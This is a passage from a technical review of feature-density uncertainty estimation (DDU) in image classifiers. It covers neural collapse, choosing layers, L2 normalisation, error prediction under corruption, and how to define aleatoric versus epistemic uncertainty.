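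The softmax function probably causes part of this correlation. Suppose two ensemble members have logit differences of 0.5 and −0.5 on one input, and 5.5 and 4.5 on another. The gap between the members is one unit on both inputs, but the mutual information is 0.030 nats for the first and 0.0008 for the second. When both members are confident, a disagreement in logits hardly changes the probabilities. Mutual information therefore tends to be high where entropy is high, even if the members' logits disagree equally everywhere. Feature density avoids this effect because it doesn't use the class probabilities.

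The twelve methods included some that rely on feature distances or densities, such as SNGP and PostNet. PostNet fits a density to each class's features and uses it to set the concentration of a Dirichlet distribution. But SNGP and PostNet both express their uncertainty through a distribution over class probabilities, and the formula splits that uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Mucsányi and colleagues left DDU, DUQ and the Mahalanobis method out of this comparison because these methods don't produce such a distribution.

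The result closest to DDU's approach pairs the Mahalanobis score with the output of an ordinary network. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement and was the best of all the methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet images. This supports using separate estimates for the two kinds of uncertainty, but the Mahalanobis method had an advantage over DDU because it learned to combine scores from several layers using examples with the same type and severity of corruption as the test images. It was no longer the best method when the corruption became more severe.

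A low correlation with entropy is also not enough, since random numbers would have a correlation near zero. The density must detect unfamiliar inputs too, and DDU did this worst of the methods, with an AUROC of 0.675 on the corrupted images. It scored about as low on near-OOD images in the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* disputes that high correlation shows a failure to separate the uncertainties. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training set, accurate estimates of both uncertainties should be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is inevitable on ImageNet for this reason, but estimate it at no more than 0.45. They got this figure by comparing annotator disagreement with a model's epistemic score. Noise in either would lower the correlation, so the inevitable part may be larger,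 though it would have to be much larger to explain correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

The orthogonality paper proposes changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly changing labels should raise only the aleatoric one. The paper tested ensembles and three other ways of sampling networks, but no density methods. Ensembles did best overall. As the training set grew, their epistemic estimates fell, but their aleatoric estimates rose when they should have stayed constant.

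Mukhoti and colleagues ran the part of this test that varies the amount of data. The part with random labels could be difficult for DDU because GDA uses the labels to assign features to Gaussians. Random labels would mix features from different classes and widen every covariance, so the density of a test image could change even if the feature extractor and the training images stayed the same.

High correlations also occur outside image classification. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one Bayesian network. The correlation fell after removing the samples with the highest total uncertainty, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. That inference is weak, because restricting the range of two related quantities usually lowers their correlation anyway.

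*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods on data where the true values of both uncertainties are known, so correlation between the two need not count against a method. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to the true values. However, the data were tables with numerical targets, so the result is little evidence about the softmax classifiers in which SNGP mixes unfamiliarity into the class probabilities.

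## Can a different layer or training method restore the separation?

DDU fits its density to the features just before the final linear layer. Training shapes these features most directly for predicting labels, so they may lack information about unfamiliar inputs that earlier layers still contain. Two possible remedies are to fit the density to an earlier layer or to change the training so that the last features keep more of this information. Research on both remedies uses neural collapse.

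### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after a network already classifies all its training examples correctly, and it has four properties:

1. The features of each class's training examples shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
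3. The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

Neural collapse concerns training examples of the same class, while feature collapse can involve any distinct inputs. If every 7 has the same features and a shoe lies far away, the network shows neural collapse, but the shoe is easy to detect. If the 7s stay spread out and the shoe lands among them, there is feature collapse without neural collapse. (Strictly, complete neural collapse is also a form of feature collapse, since different 7s end up with identical features, but this alone doesn't hide a shoe.)

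The effect on density depends on how far unfamiliar inputs move. Suppose the 7s have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and a shoe is 5 away from their mean. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 and the shoe's distance to 2, the shoe goes from 5 standard deviations away to 20. If its distance shrinks to 0.2 instead, it is only 2 standard deviations away and looks familiar. Much of the dispute about neural collapse is over which case is typical. Tighter classes also risk making a smudge halfway between them look unfamiliar, as in the two-Gaussian model.

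### Fitting the density to an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to choose an earlier layer of a network that someone has already trained. For each layer they compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the training features around their class means and $\Sigma_T$ is their covariance around the overall mean. The trace adds up the variances in all directions, so this is the share of the variance that lies within classes. In the earlier four-point example, the variance within classes is 2 and the distance between the class means adds 4, so the share is 0.33. Under complete neural collapse it is zero.

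They treat a layer as collapsed if the share is below 0.2. Among the remaining layers, they pick the one where assigning each validation image to the nearest class mean is most accurate. If the share is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers just before and after the collapse. Of the four networks for which they give figures, the chosen layer had a share of 0.73 in Wide-ResNet-28-10 and between 0.26 and 0.28 in the other three.

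An intermediate layer usually has too many outputs for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The chosen layer of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 has 131,072 outputs per image, so the matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss compute a covariance within each channel instead. They then apply a Tucker decomposition, which resembles principal component analysis but reduces the number of channels and the number of image positions separately. This projection barely changed the nearest-mean accuracy, and the within-class share stayed above 0.2 in all four networks.

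The last step fits new models to the projected features. One Gaussian per class, as in DDU, gives the density after a further reduction in dimension. A new linear classifier gives the class probabilities and therefore the entropy. The later layers of the original network are no longer used, and its weights don't change.

The within-class share is only a proxy for how well feature density can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures variation among familiar images, so a layer could preserve the slant of every 7 while discarding the laces that distinguish a shoe from a digit. A high share also doesn't prevent ambiguous inputs from getting low density. In the two-Gaussian model with 512 features, the share is 0.56 at a separation of 40 standard deviations, yet nearly every ambiguous input falls below the density threshold. The method therefore has to be tested in experiments.

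One such experiment compared ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation. In the ordinary network, the share fell below 0.2 some way before the final layer. Spectral normalisation delayed this until the final layer, so the features that DDU uses had not yet collapsed. It also lowered the nearest-mean accuracy of every layer except the last two, meaning the network separated the classes later. The ordinary network also had accurate, uncollapsed layers, but they came earlier.

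This suggests that spectral normalisation might help density by delaying neural collapse, whether or not it preserves pixel distances. Jimenez and Katzfuss also give a small example where the label depends almost entirely on the first of two inputs. With a loose limit on the spectral norm, changing the second input affected an earlier layer but had no visible effect on the last features. With a tight limit, it affected the last features too.

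### Dirty-MNIST without spectral normalisation

Mukhoti and colleagues did not report Dirty-MNIST results for a ResNet without spectral normalisation. Jimenez and Katzfuss added that comparison, using density to separate clothing from digits and entropy to separate ambiguous digits from clean ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Network | Clothing against digits | Ambiguous against clean digits |
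|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, intermediate layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, intermediate layer | 1.0 | 0.95 |

ResNet-18 detected clothing without spectral normalisation or features from an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss see a modest improvement from both in density plots, but it is too small to change the rounded AUROC. Spectral normalisation probably doesn't explain why the original DDU result was so much better than LeNet's.

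Using the earlier layer made a clear difference for VGG-16. Both rows use the same trained weights, so the network's earlier layers contained information about clothing that its last features had lost. This is more direct evidence of feature collapse than a comparison between architectures, although the projection also changed the number of features. The result also shows that density can work without residual connections.

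In the ambiguity column, by contrast, spectral normalisation lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.84, so it may have weakened the signal that DDU takes from the softmax. The intermediate layer did better than that, but worse than the ordinary softmax in both architectures. (VGG-16's score fell from 0.98 to 0.95, although an appendix to the paper describes it as rising.) On these figures, the best choice for VGG-16 would be to take density from the intermediate layer and entropy from the original output, which DDU allows.

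There are two reasons for caution about the drop to 0.84. The table contains single values with no measure of spread, so an unlucky training run could be responsible. A higher AUROC also isn't necessarily a better estimate of ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues reported that 37% of the "ambiguous" digits have unambiguous labels. If a network gave those images the same entropies as clean digits and ranked all the others higher, its AUROC would be

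$$0.63 + \tfrac12 \times 0.37 \approx 0.82.$$

So 0.84 is not far from what accurate entropies might produce, and part of the 0.97 could come from slightly higher entropy on images that merely look synthetic. Comparing the entropies with the label distributions used to build the dataset would help settle this.

On CIFAR-10, the new classifier on an intermediate layer of Wide-ResNet-28-10 was slightly less accurate than the original network (95.8% vs. 96.0%, over ten runs), but its expected calibration error was only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the original. Temperature scaling alone removed more than half of the calibration error in Mukhoti and colleagues' networks, so much of this improvement may be possible without using an earlier layer.

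Earlier layers may help less when unfamiliar images differ less from the training images than clothing does from digits. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a detector that combines Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. Adding features from a middle layer raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.899 to 0.916 but left it at about 0.896 on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. We would expect this if middle layers mostly respond to texture and colour. However, each figure comes from one run, and the AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.013 between runs.

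### L2 normalisation

L2 normalisation changes the training instead of the layer. It divides the features by their length, $z / \lVert z \rVert$, before the final linear layer, so the classifier can use only their direction. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added this step to DDU's networks and trained 15 of each kind on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for feature density.

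| Network | Epochs | SVHN, mean | SVHN, worst run | CIFAR-100, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DDU | 350 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-18, DDU | 60 | 0.912 | 0.848 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-18, DDU with L2 | 60 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 350 | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 100 | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-50, DDU with L2 | 100 | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.894 |

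L2 normalisation roughly matched or beat the full DDU training in less than a third of the epochs, and the gain was largest in the worst runs. With ResNet-50, the best run with L2 reached 0.955 on SVHN, while ordinary DDU ranged from 0.903 to 0.987 depending only on the random start. That range is wider than many of the differences between methods in this field, so results from single runs deserve little weight.

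Spectral normalisation mattered less once L2 normalisation was in use. Without L2 normalisation, it raised the mean AUROC on SVHN from 0.889 to 0.912 for ResNet-18s with DDU's other architectural changes. When the same networks used L2 normalisation, the mean AUROC was 0.944 without spectral normalisation and 0.938 with it.

After 60 epochs, L2 normalisation had also made within-class variation 13 to 16 times smaller relative to the variation between classes. This reduction is a sign of neural collapse, but it doesn't show that collapse caused the better detection. In ResNet-18s trained without L2 normalisation, one measure of collapse, which falls as collapse increases, had a correlation of −0.89 with AUROC over all of training. But collapse and AUROC both increase as a network learns, and the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350.

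The 2022 paper therefore includes an intervention in which, from epoch 50, one copy of each network continued with the usual loss while another was trained to increase neural collapse by minimising its measures directly. After two epochs, the average AUROC had risen by 0.038 in the second group and 0.008 in the first. The added collapse helped only at first, and after about five epochs nearly all the networks in the second group had passed their peak and were getting worse as collapse increased.

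In a follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) give an apparently opposite explanation, that L2 normalisation works by freeing the features from neural collapse. They normalise the features during training, remove the normalisation at test time, and use the length of the feature vector as the score, not its density.

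Scaling $z$ doesn't change $z/\lVert z \rVert$, so the loss has no slope along $z$ and its gradient is perpendicular to $z$. A perpendicular step of length $\eta$ changes the length of the features to

$$\sqrt{\lVert z \rVert^2 + \eta^2},$$

which is always longer. A vector of length 10 grows to 10.05 after a step of 1. (Training actually changes the weights, so this describes the features only approximately.) Features that training has moved a lot should therefore be long, and Haas and colleagues found this pattern among the training images. Unfamiliar images had shorter features. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the AUROC of feature length was 0.778 after 350 epochs of ordinary training and 0.974 after 60 epochs with L2. For VGG-16, it rose from 0.824 to 0.958.

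The two explanations are compatible because they concern different properties of the features. Ordinary neural collapse makes the features within a class more uniform in both direction and length. L2 normalisation makes the directions collapse faster but lets the lengths vary.

Normalising the features after training can also help. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared Mahalanobis distance with and without first dividing each feature vector by its length. The normalised version was better in 93% of comparisons with VGG-13 and 61% with a vision transformer, though it was rarely among the best of the 22 scores tested.

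### Detectors built on the collapsed geometry

Under neural collapse, the class means of a ten-class network span only nine directions, and familiar features lie almost entirely within them. An unfamiliar input may have features that point elsewhere. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the share of the features' length that lies in the main directions of the training features,

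$$\text{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert Pz \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert},$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. The score is 1 for features entirely within them and 0 for features at right angles to them. Suppose the class means are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), measured from their average. A class mean scores 1 and an unfamiliar point at (2, 8) scores 0.24. But an unfamiliar point at (8, 0) also scores 1, because NECO ignores how far out it lies.

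In support, Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared the class means with the mean feature vector of SVHN or CIFAR-100 images. This mean vector became nearly perpendicular to the class means as training went on. The result is weaker evidence than it appears because it concerns only the average of the unfamiliar features. If half the unfamiliar images had features at (2, 0.1) and half at (−2, 0.1), their average would be (0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to both class means, even though every image's features would be very close to one of them. *BootOOD* (2025) likewise criticises NECO and similar methods for assuming a strong separation in angle between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

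This kind of score may be less likely to mistake ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones. In a fully collapsed ten-class network with class means of length 1, the features of an ambiguous digit halfway between two means still have length 0.67 in the subspace spanned by the means. If the ambiguous digit and a clear one each have a component of length 0.1 outside that subspace, their NECO scores are 0.989 and 0.995, which are nearly the same. Gaussians fitted to tightly collapsed classes would instead place the ambiguous digit many standard deviations from both means. A test on Dirty-MNIST could show whether real ambiguous digits behave this way.

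### Does more collapse help or hurt?

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that stronger collapse improves OOD detection. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. A penalty limited collapse in the main part of each network, and fixed, evenly spread weights encouraged it in two added layers near the output. For VGG-17, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also wrongly accepted 87.6% of unfamiliar ones at the end of the main part, compared with 65.1% in the collapsed layers.

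This seems to contradict Jimenez and Katzfuss, who look for a layer before the collapse. But Harun and colleagues score inputs by an energy computed from the logits, which benefits from well-separated classes and depends little on variation within a class, whereas density uses that variation. Their results also include an exception, a version with one added layer that was slightly more collapsed than the version with two, by their main measure, but accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar images.

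The conflict with *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain. The paper identifies collapse as a cause of failure for both distance scores and logit scores, including energy. Its networks were each trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. In six of eight datasets, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 had only about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. Training on tissue slides alone, for example, does little to make a network represent what all the slides have in common.

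Even there, unfamiliar features had a larger component outside the class directions than familiar ones did in 28 of 30 comparisons on those six datasets. This agrees with NECO. But the component can be too small for a distance score to use. For example, if familiar features deviate by about 0.001 in some direction and unfamiliar ones by 0.005, an exact Mahalanobis distance would place the unfamiliar ones five standard deviations away in that direction. Adding 0.01 to the covariance's diagonal would reduce that direction's contribution to the squared distance from 25 to 0.0025.

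The most likely reason for the disagreement is the training data. A network that separates 100 varied ImageNet classes needs many kinds of features, and some of them will respond to unfamiliar photographs even after collapse. A network trained on tissue slides has fewer kinds. If this explanation is right, more varied features should help, and Yang and colleagues found that they do. They took information from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a wide range of images, removed the part that distinguishes the classes, and trained the network to predict the rest as an additional task. With Mahalanobis distance, the share of images from other domains that the detector wrongly accepted fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points. A detector using DINOv2's own features wrongly accepted only 1.1% of such images, but it also accepted 81.2% of images from unseen classes in the training domain, so DINOv2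 could not replace the trained network.

Ray also reports harm from collapse. Adding a loss that pulls features towards their class centres lowered the mean AUROC over three OOD sets from 0.948 to 0.937. The comparison used one random start, and five runs with the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop is consistent with the 2022 intervention, in which continued pressure towards collapse eventually made detection worse.

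The best score may also depend on the amount of collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class centres and decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on reconstructing the features did better in less collapsed ones. They used measures of collapse in VGG-13 to choose a list of good scores for ResNet-18 without any OOD images. But for ImageNet models and vision transformers, their lists were about as good as random lists of the same length.

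## Does feature density measure epistemic uncertainty?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether feature density detects unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty often occur together, but a network can predict a familiar input badly or classify an unfamiliar one correctly for good reasons.

### Why density might track missing knowledge

Mukhoti and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to fall once an unfamiliar input joins the training set. Density meets this requirement, sometimes after very few examples are added. As the section on merging signals showed, if a group makes up a share $f$ of a class, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group's centre and the class mean is at most $(1-f)/f$. Adding 10 images of similar shoes to a class of 5,000 images makes this limit 500. With 512 features, the average squared distance of a class member from the mean is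 about 512, so ten shoes are enough to make the centre of their group look as familiar as an ordinary training image.

A rough calculation also links density to prediction error. Suppose a two-class network estimates the label probabilities at $x$ from the labels of $n$ similar training inputs. Its expected log loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $1/(2n)$, which is 0.05 nats for 10 labels and 0.0005 for 1,000. If there are $N$ training inputs and "similar" means within a region of volume $v$, then $n \approx N v\, q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the density at $x$, and the excess loss is about

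$$\frac{1}{2 N v\, q(x)}.$$

The excess loss is inversely proportional to the density. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) cites a similar approximate relation for Bayesian methods.

The third argument is that density agrees with ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble's mutual information did, and the two moved in the expected directions as the training set grew. Young gives a reason to discount this agreement. Consider linear models that start from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and train until they fit every label exactly. Training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If $x_\perp$ is the part of a new input outside those directions, the variance of the models' predictions is

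$$\alpha^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2.$$

Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the disagreement, although the data contain the same information about the label. Because $\lVert x_\perp \rVert$ is a distance from the training data, we would expect disagreement to resemble density in this setting whether or not either measures missing knowledge. Young also describes a setting in which training drives all the members to the same predictions, so their disagreement falls to zero even though epistemic uncertainty remains.

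### What density leaves out

The excess loss formula includes the number of training inputs $N$, but a density integrates to one however large $N$ is. Ten times as much data from the same source would cut the excess loss to a tenth and leave the true density unchanged. Paplhám and colleagues make a similar objection to treating OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data and a ratio of input densities doesn't. PostNet partly avoids the problem by multiplying each class's density by its number of training examples. DDU doesn't do this, so if its density rises as the training set grows, the features or the fitted Gaussians must have changed.

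Density also barely reflects how hard the labels are to learn. In an example of Young's, an input is either 0 or 1, and all the training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 never changes, but a single hidden coin flip decided it. Only data collected at 1 can reveal that label, and one observation is enough. Density is a sensible measure here, since it is zero at 1 until someone collects data there. But suppose we already know that every label at 1 is a fresh coin flip. The density at 1 is still zero, even though we have nothing left to learn about the labels there.

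Density can also miss epistemic uncertainty in a familiar region if the labels there are complicated. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the training density. The function oscillates rapidly near the left end, the training data are very sparse around the middle, and the noise is largest on the right. They compared the 20% of inputs with the lowest density to the 20% where the prediction was furthest from the true function. At most 35% of the inputs in either set were in both.

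They then tested 14 methods, including DDU, on images labeled by several annotators. They measured epistemic uncertainty as regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction, and treated the annotators' votes as the true label probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking by how well they identified regret barely agreed with their ranking by OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, because the regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93. Agreement was better with other losses (0.22 to 0.53) and on a dataset of faces with age estimates (0.64 and 0.47). Good OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify regret.

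Density's success at choosing digits to label in active learning, and its failures elsewhere, don't show whether it measures epistemic uncertainty either. Paplhám and colleagues also chose images to label by their true regret, which a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty in this sense would give. On seven image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, this generally did about as well as random choice or worse. A label is valuable if it improves predictions across the whole test set, and an unusual image can have high regret even if labeling it does little to improve the network's predictions on other images.

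### Dependence on the features

Li and colleagues object that a feature-based score measures only whether an input's features are far from those seen in training. That distance depends on which features the network learned. In their example, a network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes mapped dogs to features close to those of its training images.

Feature density also depends on how the network encodes the features. Suppose a single feature $z$ has a standard normal distribution. An input with $z = 5$ has a density of about 0.0000015, compared with 0.4 at the centre. If we replace $z$ with $w = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 has a density of 1, so density no longer distinguishes this input from the others. We can still recover $z$ from $w$, so a classifier that undoes the change makes the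 same predictions. Multiplying all features by a constant shifts every log density equally, which preserves the ranking of inputs by density within one network, but a nonlinear change like this one can alter that ranking.

Density also lacks natural units of uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, illustrates this with a learner that has narrowed the probability of a label down to either 0 or 1. The two remaining models disagree completely, so epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but near its minimum if it means the number of models still in play. If it means low density, it depends on how many training inputs lie near the input in question compared with elsewhere.

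Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, also objects that density-based uncertainty is unbounded or lacks theoretical justification, but accepts that it can rank predictions coherently. For methods that output several predictions per input, he proposes testing whether the variance of the predictions equals their average squared distance from the true label frequency. For example, if two members predict 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. The method passes if the label occurs in half of such cases, because the average squared error is also 0.01, but fails if it occurs in 80% of them, because the error is then 0.10. The test can't be applied to a log density alone, such as −325, because it doesn't predict the size of the error.

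### Can density predict errors?

Postels and colleagues argued in 2022 that an epistemic score should carry information about whether predictions are correct, and tested whether existing scores do so on shifted data. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, to the test images at five levels of severity. For each kind, they combined the corrupted images of all severities with the clean ones and measured how well each score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones.

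They ran the same test on segmentation, pixel by pixel. Cityscapes-C contains street photographs with the same corruptions. For a more realistic shift, they made CARLA-C with the driving simulator CARLA. The training scenes were set at midday, and the test scenes gradually changed to dusk or heavier rain. The table gives AUROCs over five runs.

| Score | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
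|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Density with a reconstruction loss | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density performed worst of the scores on three of the four datasets and nearly tied for worst on the other. On CARLA-C it was below chance, as density tended to be slightly lower for correctly classified pixels than for misclassified ones, possibly because dusk and rain change the appearance of large areas, such as road and sky, that the network still classifies correctly. DDU's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 88.4% and the softmax network's was 88.2%, so a poor classifier doesn't explain the results.

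Even an AUROC of 0.673 may overstate how well density identifies errors among similar images. Suppose half the test images are clean, with 10% errors, and half are corrupted, with 50% errors. A score based only on whether an image was corrupted would have an AUROC of 0.74, although it couldn't separate errors from correct predictions within either half.

Postels and colleagues argue that density performs poorly because features contain much information that has no bearing on whether a prediction is correct, and a density score doesn't use the predicted probabilities to separate it from the information that does. They support this with SNGP, which takes its uncertainty from its predictions and which they report was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy. Their table doesn't fully support the claim about softmax entropy, which scored 0.854 on CARLA-C against SNGP's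 0.853, but SNGP was far better than density everywhere.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the first when they checked whether density separates corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. To see the difference, consider a network that classifies clean and blurred pictures of an unambiguous truck and an ambiguous animal, and gets both trucks right and both animals wrong. A score that is high for the two blurred pictures and low for the others detects blur perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5 for errors. Entropy that is high for the two animals and low for the trucks predicts errors perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5 for blur. DDU uses both signals, so the fair test of the whole method would reject low-density inputs first and then rank the rest by entropy.

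This is a good defence of DDU's design, but a weaker one of density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Expected loss is the sum of an aleatoric part and regret, so density could rank regret well and still miss errors caused by ambiguity. But on CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between expected loss and regret, so a score that ranked regret well on those images would have to rank expected loss well too. This isn't conclusive, because they used clean images and log loss, while Postels and colleagues counted wrong predictions on corrupted images. Still, it makes it unlikely that ambiguity alone explains density's poor scores on CIFAR10-C.

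Density does sometimes predict errors. In Mukhoti and colleagues' segmentation test on ordinary Pascal VOC photographs, DDU identified misclassified pixels better than both softmax and a three-network ensemble.

### Blur and noise

As with the blurred faces earlier, corruptions can cause both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose blur hides part of a 4. Of the digits that look like this after blurring, 70% are 4s and 30% are 9s, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.611 nats. A network that has never seen blurred digits might still output (0.99, 0.01), which gives an expected log loss of 1.389 nats. The difference, 0.778 nats, is epistemic. Training on enough blurred digits could remove the epistemic part, but the 0.611 nats would remain.

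DDU could handle this example correctly. Before the classifier trains on blurred digits, their feature density would be low, so DDU would label them OOD without using their misleading entropy. After training, their density would be high and their entropy close to 0.611, so DDU would label them ambiguous.

But the low density in the first stage doesn't show how much uncertainty more data could remove. Darkening a clear 4 might lower its density just as much without hiding any strokes. Training on dark digits could remove nearly all the uncertainty, while training on blurred ones would remove only about half of the loss. To find out which case applies, one has to collect such images, retrain the network and see how far the loss falls.

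### The same distance as aleatoric uncertainty

Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, treat low feature density as a sign of aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. They track pedestrians in video and pass each detected region through a frozen encoder, a network whose weights no longer change. They fit one Gaussian to the features of all the calibration images and use the Mahalanobis distance from its mean as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They reason that blur, occlusion and sensor noise push features away from the usual distribution, and that no further computation can recover the missing detail.

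Their epistemic score combines weak support from neighbouring features, a loss of variety among those neighbours, and inconsistency between the encoder's layers. The system switches to a larger detector when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric one is low. They report that choosing models by uncertainty saved about 60% of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

The two groups name the uncertainty differently partly because they consider different actions. Mukhoti and colleagues ask whether more training data would help, and a blurred pedestrian could count as epistemic because a model can be trained on blurred pedestrians. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a bigger model would help with the current frame, and for a badly blurred pedestrian it may not. The Mahalanobis distance could be equally large in both cases. Whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on the action someone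 can take, and the distance contains no information about that.

However, the distance doesn't measure label ambiguity. In the earlier example with class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a single Gaussian fitted to both classes has its mean at (2, 0), where the label is most ambiguous. That point would get the lowest aleatoric score, and the unfamiliar point (0, 8) would get a high one. Kumar and colleagues say the distance responds to corruption and not to gaps in the training data, but a clean picture from an unusual angle can also have features far from the mean.

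Their evidence for the split is also weaker than it looks. The aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.48 with detection error in one video, but error can come from either kind of uncertainty. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.048 over 21,324 detections, but the authors chose the weights of the epistemic parts partly to reduce that correlation. The formula for neighbour support may reduce it further. Each neighbour at distance $d$ contributes

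$$F(d) = \frac{\exp(-d/\tau)}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

and a large total is supposed to mean weak support. With $\tau = 1$ and a tiny $\epsilon$, moving an input from 1 to 5 units away from all its neighbours makes the total more than 1,000 times smaller. Taken literally, this part of the epistemic score is near zero for the most isolated inputs, which are the ones with the largest Mahalanobis distances.

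### Are two categories enough?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that such conflicts arise because researchers use two words for too many quantities. They list densities, variances and information measures among the published definitions of epistemic uncertainty. They propose to start from a decision and its loss $\ell$. If $p$ is the model's belief about an unknown $z$, and $a^*$ is the best action given that belief, the uncertainty is the loss the model expects from that action,

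$$h[p] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a^*, z)].$$

Uncertainty can be measured as the lowest expected loss achievable under the model's current beliefs, which is the entropy for log loss and the variance for squared error. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower this loss. Mutual information only estimates the reduction from unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor.

Feature density is the same whatever the loss, so it does not by itself measure regret, the extra expected loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Paplhám and colleagues give an example in which a picture is a cat with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss, but zero if only the chosen class matters, because the model still chooses "cat". At best, density could help estimate regret for a particular loss.

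The ICLR blog post questions whether there is a boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a chatbot doesn't know what a user's question means, the uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking the user to clarify. The post cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who conclude that modellers use the two labels to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. It recommends that researchers define the terms each time they use them, rather than abandon them, and choose scores by task. It also describes an approach almost identical to DDU's, which first checks whether an input is too far from the training data and then checks the softmax uncertainty. Practitioners can use these checks to decide when a classifier should abstain, without having to label either score aleatoric or epistemic.

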